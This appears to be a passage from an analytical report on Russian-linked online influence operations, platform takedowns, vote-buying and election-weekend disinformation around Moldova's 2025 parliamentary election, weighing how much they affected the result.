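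Only 299 posts, about 1 per cent of the total, mentioned Moldova Mare. The switch still matters for attribution, because sincere Victory supporters would probably not have changed parties on instruction and hidden their past. Shor's network had also helped Furtună in the 2024 presidential election. The EU sanctioned both her and the party before the vote, and ODIHR reports that the sanctions on her kept the party from opening a campaign bank account.

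### Other fake accounts and paid advertisements

Other monitors found networks that may have been just as large, but had no one inside them. Expert Forum, a Romanian think tank, tracked 100 inauthentic TikTok accounts that drew 13.9 million views between 5 August and 4 September, mostly with attacks on PAS. It later found a matching network on Facebook. Promo-LEX, a Moldovan election-monitoring group, found 500 fake TikTok accounts that posted the same videos and graphics and drew 1.3 million views in three days. Twenty-five core accounts led the network, which used two election hashtags to push its posts into TikTok's trending lists.

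The Associated Press story in Newsday presents both findings as part of a wave of campaigns attributed to Russia. But its evidence for these two networks is that the accounts were fake or coordinated and attacked PAS, Sandu and the EU, so a Russian link is a plausible inference. The evidence for the InfoLeaders, by contrast, includes recorded instructions and requests for bank details.

The evidence that AI created the profiles is also thin. AI can produce complete profiles, with photos and biographies, in minutes, as Expert Forum told the Associated Press, but that does not show how many of the 100 accounts were made that way. The Associated Press also mentioned AI bots flooding comment sections but gave no number, and it cited no sign of AI in Promo-LEX's network. Human labour was also available, as the probable commenters for hire in Bangladesh show.

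These counts can't simply be added together, because all three lists consist largely or entirely of TikTok accounts attacking PAS in the same months, and some accounts may appear on more than one. The lists also cover different periods. Expert Forum's accounts averaged 139,000 views each in a month, while the InfoLeaders averaged about 219,000 over most of a year.

Advertising was easier to trace to a sponsor. WatchDog.MD counted 1,505 advertisements on Meta's platforms between 30 April and 28 July, paid for by a network that Shor led with several other political actors. It estimated their cost at €45,000. Hundreds more ran on YouTube. The advertisements claimed that PAS would rig the election, was persecuting the Orthodox Church and had made Moldova poorer. The link to Shor is fairly direct, but a link to the Russian state has to be inferred from his other dealings. Shor denied wrongdoing.

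### Moldova24 and the Russian state media

Shor set up Moldova24 (MD24), an online television channel, in Russia after his Moldovan stations lost their licences. Recorded Future (2025) found that Moldova24 and Evrazia were using Meta advertisements to spread messages against Sandu. It judged the channel to be backed by the Russian state and "very likely" sponsored by Shor.

On 15 July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Dmitri Buimistru, one of the channel's main presenters, and called him a "key propagandist". Evrazia was already under British, American and EU sanctions over alleged voter bribery in 2024. Sanctions can freeze money and bank accounts, but they do not take a channel offline.

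Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, later disclosed a case involving another Russian outlet, Sputnik Moldova. Its threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a former editor-in-chief of the outlet used Claude to turn Moldovan and Romanian news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, and other outlets repeated them so that the stories seemed independently confirmed.

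The same person also spread fabricated claims about Sandu before the 2025 election. Anthropic does not say that Claude wrote those claims, and its report covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, after the vote. The only exact match Anthropic found for one of the editor's Claude-written posts had about 2,000 views. The case is good evidence of how state media used AI, but it adds little to what is known about AI in the election campaign.

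### What the platforms removed

TikTok published by far the most detail. Its report *How we protected the safety of our community during Moldova's parliamentary elections* (2025) says the company disrupted five networks in August and September, with at least 7,593 accounts between them. The networks had promoted pro-Russian politicians and tried to discredit the government. *No political advertising on TikTok*, an article by Moldova's state news agency, Moldpres, says TikTok had removed three other networks with more than 400 accounts earlier in the year. Together, these match the total of eight covert operations that TikTok gives for 2025.

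TikTok also removed more than 134,000 fake accounts between 1 July and election day and blocked the creation of another 268,000 spam accounts in Moldova. These totals are a poor measure of political interference because people also use fake accounts to sell things or inflate follower counts. TikTok's October post does not name the operators of the five networks or mention the InfoLeaders. By late September, however, most of the 253 accounts that DFRLab studied had disappeared from their platforms, though the group had already collected 55 million views.

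Some networks return after removal. During 2025 TikTok deleted more than 40,000 accounts worldwide that were connected with networks it had already taken down. The company also set up an election centre with Moldova's election commission to direct users to reliable information. The centre had about 88,000 visits by late October.

The public record on Google's measures seems contradictory. ODIHR's final report states that Google and YouTube provided no data on measures specific to the Moldovan elections. But Google told the Associated Press before the vote that it had shut down more than 1,000 YouTube channels for taking part in coordinated influence operations against Moldova.

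Most of the difference comes from the dates covered. Google described the terminations as part of its work on the 2025 elections but counted them from June 2024, so the total also covers that year's presidential election and referendum. It gave no separate figure for the 2025 campaign and did not say who ran the channels or how many people watched them. ODIHR also wrote that Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not communicate publicly on Moldovan issues during the campaign. That is harder to reconcile with the company's statement to a news agency in the week of the election, which the observers may have missed or not counted.

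Meta and Telegram also provided no election-specific data, and Meta, Telegram and Alphabet did not answer ODIHR's requests for a meeting. The lack of data is a serious gap because so many Moldovans use Facebook and the curators ran the InfoLeaders through Telegram.

### Takedown requests and blocked websites

Moldovan authorities sent the platforms around 1,000 takedown requests during the campaign, and the platforms did not act on most of them. Civil society groups reported over 12,500 posts, accounts and networks. The groups said the platforms acted on fewer than half of these, often late, but became faster towards the end. From 1 September the European Commission held weekly meetings between the two sides. ODIHR judged the platforms' response inadequate.

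These rates are hard to interpret because neither the authorities nor the platforms explained their decisions. A refusal could mean that a company was negligent or that the request was weak. Moldpres' *Moldova's Intelligence and Security Service, Police, ANRCETI ask to block over 400 TikTok channels* gives some idea of what officials objected to. Of the 443 TikTok channels they wanted blocked, 98 spread false claims that Moldova was involved in the war in Ukraine and 12 alleged preparations to rig the election. Another 128 were listed for defamatory attacks on public figures, a category that could easily include harsh but legal criticism of politicians.

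The government had more control over websites. Since 2024 the Security and Intelligence Service has been able to block them outside a state of emergency. In the first nine months of 2025 it ordered more than 85 sites blocked, including 35 during the campaign and 22 on 27 September, the day before the vote. EDMO's *Republic of Moldava two days before the elections* (2025) reports over 100 blocked fake news sites, presumably over a longer period. Most of the 2025 orders were against Moldova24's many websites and HaiTV, a free streaming service that carried Moldova24 and several Russian channels.

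The service did not publish its decisions, and there is no complete register of blocked sites. ODIHR recommended that only courts be able to order blocking, on criteria set out in law, with published reasons and a right of appeal. It also wanted the authorities to publish their takedown requests and the results.

Some opposition politicians, including Alexandr Stoianoglo and Ion Chicu of the Alternativa bloc and the independent candidate Olesea Stamate, complained that the campaign against disinformation was being used against the opposition, and that their disagreement with the government was being labelled a "threat to peace". ODIHR did not endorse the complaint, but it found that some advertising by civil society groups appeared to target particular opposition parties, possibly in breach of the limits on campaign spending by third parties. Outsiders cannot check whether officials treated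 ordinary opponents of PAS as part of a Russian operation without seeing the requests and blocking decisions.

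## What happened on election weekend, and did the operations affect the result?

On 23 September Russia's foreign intelligence service (SVR) issued a press release claiming that the EU and NATO planned to occupy Moldova. According to ODIHR, the SVR also predicted that "gross falsifications" of the results would bring Moldovans onto the streets. The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism found at least 33 articles about the press release on state-controlled websites, X and Telegram. Belarusian state media repeated the claim, as did the Russian and French accounts of the Chinese broadcaster CGTN.

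Critics of Moldova's election commission had a legitimate complaint about the polling stations for voters from Transnistria. On the advice of the security services, the commission moved five of the 12 stations to towns at least 30 kilometres from the security zone, and it announced the new addresses only on 26 September. Police had warned of bomb threats and said that emergency services could not freely enter the zone. The commission's three opposition-appointed members objected that journeys of about 50 kilometres might put people off voting. The commission had already cut the number of stations from 30 in 2024 to 12, and the number of ballots from 90,000 to 23,500.

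Accounts linked to Russian influence operations had been posting about voting in Transnistria for months. *A Data Driven Analysis*, a study by Martinescu and Dima for the British think tank the Foreign Policy Centre, counted about 263 such posts from 78 accounts between 4 June and 23 September, including 55 on 21 September. The posts presented the cuts as ethnic discrimination and falsely claimed that an attack on Transnistria was imminent.

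### Election weekend

Activity peaked on 27 and 28 September across all the Russian-aligned networks that the G7 Rapid Response Mechanism was tracking. The main theme was fraud. Some videos supposedly showed people throwing away or burning ballots cast for the opposition, and the version with English subtitles drew at least five million views on X. In a separate video, an unidentified man in a ballot office burned ballots stamped for pro-Russian parties. The Mechanism judged this video highly likely to be staged and attributed all these videos to Storm-1516. Storm-1516 also spread a story that actors were voting for PAS at several polling stations in Verona.

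International observers saw nothing like this. They visited 1,314 polling stations, more than half of those in the country, and assessed the voting positively in 99 per cent of them. They also watched 122 counts and assessed 113 positively. The problems they recorded at the other nine were mostly procedural, such as officials not counting all the ballots in the box or signing the results form in advance. The commission published scanned results forms from every polling station, so parties could compare them with their own records. BROD's *Parliamentary Election Observation Mission in Moldova 2025*, a report by one of EDMO's regional hubs, also found that stolen ballots and stuffed ballot boxes were "practically absent".

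On Sunday a large cyberattack hit host.md, a web-hosting platform. The government's IT security service responded by blocking the platform, which took about 4,000 websites offline. Prime Minister Dorin Recean also reported attacks that weekend on the election commission's website and some polling stations abroad. He said the authorities had stopped them and the vote was not disrupted.

Bomb threats interrupted voting at some stations for Transnistrian voters and held up traffic on the bridges over the Nistru. Polling stations in Belgium, Italy, Spain, Romania and the United States also received threats. Posts falsely claimed that many of the bridges had closed for construction. Observers found long queues but no such closures.

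ODIHR names no perpetrator for the attack on host.md or for the bomb threats. The Moldovan authorities attributed the cyberattacks around the election to Russia in general terms, which makes Russian involvement plausible but is not evidence of who carried out any particular attack. Martinescu and Dima describe the bomb threats abroad as a tactic to frighten voters, but their data end on 23 September and cannot show who made the threats. The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism makes the narrower claim that influence operations exploited reports of bomb threats to discourage people from voting.

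After the polls closed, Igor Dodon accused PAS of fraud, claimed victory and joined a small protest outside the election commission. His bloc held another protest the next day but did not file an official complaint or request a recount. In October it asked the Constitutional Court not to validate the results, but submitted no evidence, and the court confirmed them on 16 October. The fraud stories did not lead to the large protests described in the plan Bloomberg reported. Arrests before the vote may have helped prevent them, since the authorities had broken up at least one network that trained people to provoke violence.

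### The result, 2021 and the polls

Turnout was 52.21 per cent. Five parties and blocs won seats:

| Party or bloc | Votes | Share of valid votes | Seats in 2025 | Seats in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAS | 792,557 | 50.20% | 55 | 63 |
| Patriotic Electoral Bloc | 381,984 | 24.20% | 26 | 32 (Communists and Socialists only) |
| Alternativa | 125,706 | 7.96% | 8 | none |
| Our Party | 97,852 | 6.20% | 6 | none |
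| Democracy at Home | 88,679 | 5.62% | 6 | none |

PAS lost eight seats, but the Communists and Socialists also lost seats, despite having new allies. Shor's party, since banned, had won the remaining six seats in 2021. The gains went to three parties and blocs that had not been in the previous parliament.

The polls did not cover the diaspora, as ISW had pointed out, which could explain much of the surprise at PAS's majority. About 278,000 people voted abroad, and 79 per cent chose PAS, according to Good Authority's *Despite Russian meddling, Moldova’s pro-Europe party wins a majority* (2025). Inside Moldova, PAS won only about 43 or 44 per cent, which would probably not have given it a majority. A poll of residents could therefore have been accurate and still pointed to the wrong outcome. The gap between the polls and the result is not evidence that the influence operations failed or backfired.

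On a rough calculation from the vote totals, PAS would have lost its majority if 50,000 to 60,000 more of its voters had switched to other parties that won seats, or if about twice as many had stayed at home. The operations, on top of everything else that influenced the vote, clearly did not move enough voters to end that majority. They may still have contributed to PAS's loss of eight seats, but so may inflation, energy prices and four years in government.

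### How far the fakes spread

Recorded Future judged that the operations were unlikely to have substantially shaped public opinion. It made this assessment before election weekend, when the operations peaked, so the assessment does not cover the whole campaign.

The company also rated several operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure published by the Brookings Institution. The scale describes how far content travels from the accounts that first post it:

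- Category 1: the content stays in one community on one platform.
- Category 2: it appears on several platforms without spreading beyond the operation's own network, or it spreads on only one platform.
- Category 3: it reaches new audiences on several platforms.
- Category 4: it crosses into another medium, such as the mainstream press.
- Category 5: celebrities or other well-known people amplify it.
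- Category 6: it provokes a policy response or a call to violence.

Recorded Future put Undercut in Category 2, along with nearly all of Overload's material about Moldova. The Foundation to Battle Injustice reached Category 3, because pro-Kremlin influencers spread its stories on several platforms. Portal Kombat's highest rating was Category 4, which it reached because at least one mainstream news report had cited one of its sites. Recorded Future did not separately rate Storm-1516, which went on to reach the largest audience.

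The scale measures how far a video spreads, not whether it persuades viewers. A video that stays in Category 2 may convince more people than one that a celebrity shares. The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism found that Undercut and Portal Kombat attracted little engagement, which suggests a small audience, but people can believe a video without liking or sharing it.

Recorded Future put the articles debunking Overload's fakes in Category 4 because press coverage counts towards the rating even when it is hostile. It reasonably worries that these articles spread the fakes further, but someone who first sees a fake in a fact-check also learns that it is false. Recorded Future did not measure how many Moldovan voters saw the fakes this way, or what they then believed.

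ODIHR had almost the opposite complaint, finding that government departments rarely used social media, their websites or public briefings to rebut specific false stories. One rumour, for example, linked routine call-up papers for national service to the war in Ukraine. Officials denied it to journalists, but the defence ministry published little or nothing about it on its own channels. Both criticisms can be right, because it is more important to answer a rumour that many Moldovans have heard than an Overload video that hardly anyone has watched.

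More than thirty organisations monitored the election in a project coordinated by FIMI-ISAC, a network of groups that investigate foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). DFRLab's *Lessons on countering foreign manipulation from Moldova’s 2025 elections* reports that the project produced 22 incident alerts. That number reflects what the monitors detected, so it is weak evidence of the effect on voters.

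ODIHR concluded that voters had found it significantly harder to make well-informed decisions. It blamed partisan coverage in most media, a lack of investigative reporting, and disinformation on social networks. ODIHR was assessing the information available to voters and did not estimate how many people had changed their minds.

### A survey of voters

The most direct evidence about voters comes from an online survey by Isabelle DeSisto and Grigore Pop-Eleches of Princeton University, published by Good Authority. They collected 739 responses, in Romanian and Russian, in the week before the election and weighted them by age, gender, education and region to match the population. The survey put PAS at about 44 per cent among decided voters inside Moldova, very close to the actual result there.

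Respondents who often used TikTok, Telegram or the Russian network VKontakte were more likely to support the Patriotic Bloc or Alternativa. The link was strong among people over 40, while those under 40 were unlikely to support either bloc however much they used social media. For Telegram, the link appeared only among people who went to church at least once a month. This fits reports that Orthodox priests, several hundred of whom had gone on paid trips to Moscow, were using Telegram channels to influence voters.

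These results don't show that social media changed anyone's vote. People who already sympathise with Russia may prefer a Russian network and Telegram channels that share their views. The analysis accounted for language, education, gender, age and region, but not for people's earlier political opinions. It measured how often people used each platform, not whether they had seen posts from an influence operation. Dividing 739 respondents by age, church attendance and platform leaves small groups, so the detailed comparisons are less certain than the overall pattern.

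The survey also counted a vote for Alternativa as pro-Russian, although the bloc called itself pro-European, so some of the link may reflect opposition to PAS rather than support for Moscow. To measure an effect, researchers would need to follow the same people through the campaign or compare similar groups who had seen different amounts of the material.

### Democracy at Home and TikTok

An effect from online campaigning is most plausible for Democracy at Home. Judging by the polls, the party had no realistic chance of passing the 5 per cent threshold, but it did so by fewer than 10,000 votes. It reported spending only €10,474 on its campaign, less than 0.4 per cent of all contestants' spending, but its leader, Vasile Costiuc, was very visible on TikTok. Martinescu and Dima examined 2,171 posts from accounts promoting him and found about 337 duplicates. Some pairs of accounts posted almost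 identical content, which suggests the same people ran them.

After a complaint by PAS, the election commission also found, based on police evidence, that the Democracy at Home party had benefited from a coordinated network of inauthentic TikTok accounts and from the illegal involvement of George Simion, a Romanian far-right leader, in its campaign. The commission withdrew the party's public funding, and the Supreme Court of Justice upheld the decision. The Constitutional Court still validated the party's six seats.

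It is much less clear that this was a Russian operation. Pravda network sites featured Costiuc at least seven times in July and August, but that does not show who ran the TikTok accounts. Simion's support, weak polling and voters looking for an alternative to the excluded Moldova Mare could also help explain the party's success.

### Was the aim to keep people at home?

Martinescu argues in *A Vote at the Fault Line of Europe* that the main aim was "participatory deterrence", which means discouraging people from taking part by making them tired and cynical and by discrediting the election in advance. An operation that achieves this does not need to persuade anyone to vote for a particular party. Before the election, Recorded Future similarly thought the operations were meant less to secure a clear pro-Russian majority than to lower turnout, especially in the diaspora, divide the pro-European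 vote and cast doubt on the result.

Some of the content fits this argument well. In Martinescu and Dima's data, 23 TikTok posts that blamed emigrants for high property prices and rigged elections drew about 1.88 million impressions. Other posts had different aims. A similar set of 18 posts attacked the EU as a colonial power, and Costiuc's network urged people to take action. Shor's organisation had paid people to vote rather than to stay at home. The German Marshall Fund's *Lessons in Resilience* (2025) lists bringing pro-Moscow politicians to power among Russia's aims. Martinescu and Dima chose their roughly 5,200 posts for relevance, so the collection can't show which aim was most common across the campaign.

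If the operations aimed to reduce turnout, they had no visible success. Moldpres' *International Republican Institute* (2025) reports that an American observer group put turnout about 4 per cent above the 2021 level. More people voted abroad than in earlier parliamentary elections, but voting there had also become easier. The authorities had opened about 30 per cent more polling stations abroad and extended postal voting to several new countries, according to International IDEA's *Moldova, Republic of*. Turnout might have risen further without the bomb threats and the stories about fraud.

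It is even harder to tell whether the operations affected voting in Transnistria. Only 12,274 of its approximately 277,000 registered voters cast ballots. Some of the others may have believed the false stories or feared the bomb threats, but the electoral commission had also reduced the number of polling stations and moved some of them further away. Two stations ran out of ballots, and officials sent voters elsewhere.

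### Vote-buying, police raids and excluded parties

The online operations were only one part of the effort to influence the election. Shor's network assigned a coordinator to every Moldovan district, according to leaked files that Martinescu examined. In Taraclia district, organisers planned 44 meetings in 26 towns and villages in the summer of 2024, with around 600 activists. Those plans were for that year's votes, but they show why it is hard to isolate the effect of a video, since the same voter might also have met an activist or been offered money.

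ODIHR found credible evidence of extensive vote-buying schemes in 2025 as well, but gave no estimate of how many votes they changed. Between 14 July and 13 October, the authorities carried out 848 searches, detained 122 people and opened 20 criminal cases. Many of the people ODIHR interviewed thought these efforts were effective, and its observers heard that tougher penalties were a strong deterrent. On election day, police received 99 reports of people photographing their ballots, which can show a buyer how they voted, and imposed 66 fines.

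Public warnings about Russia may have helped PAS by persuading its supporters that the election was too important to miss. PAS may also have benefited from being in government. Before the official election period, the government launched a €254,300 information campaign promoting pro-European policies and announced payments of €51 a year to 295,000 school students for two years. ODIHR said these measures did not appear to break the law but might have given PAS an unfair advantage.

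The most controversial decisions came on 26 September, when the election commission excluded two parties over alleged illegal funding and links to Shor. It removed Heart of Moldova's candidates from the Patriotic Bloc's list and cancelled Moldova Mare's registration. The courts rejected Moldova Mare's final appeal a few hours before the polls closed. ODIHR criticised the timing because it limited both parties' right to an effective appeal. Martinescu and Dima (2026), in *Moldova's 2025 parliamentary elections*, warn more generally that measures meant to protect a democracy can undermine its rules if left unchecked.

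The exclusions probably did not decide who won the majority. The Patriotic Bloc stayed on the ballot, but supporters of Moldova Mare had to choose another party or stay at home. PAS received just over half of all valid votes, so it would probably have won at least 51 seats even if the remaining votes had been divided differently among its opponents.
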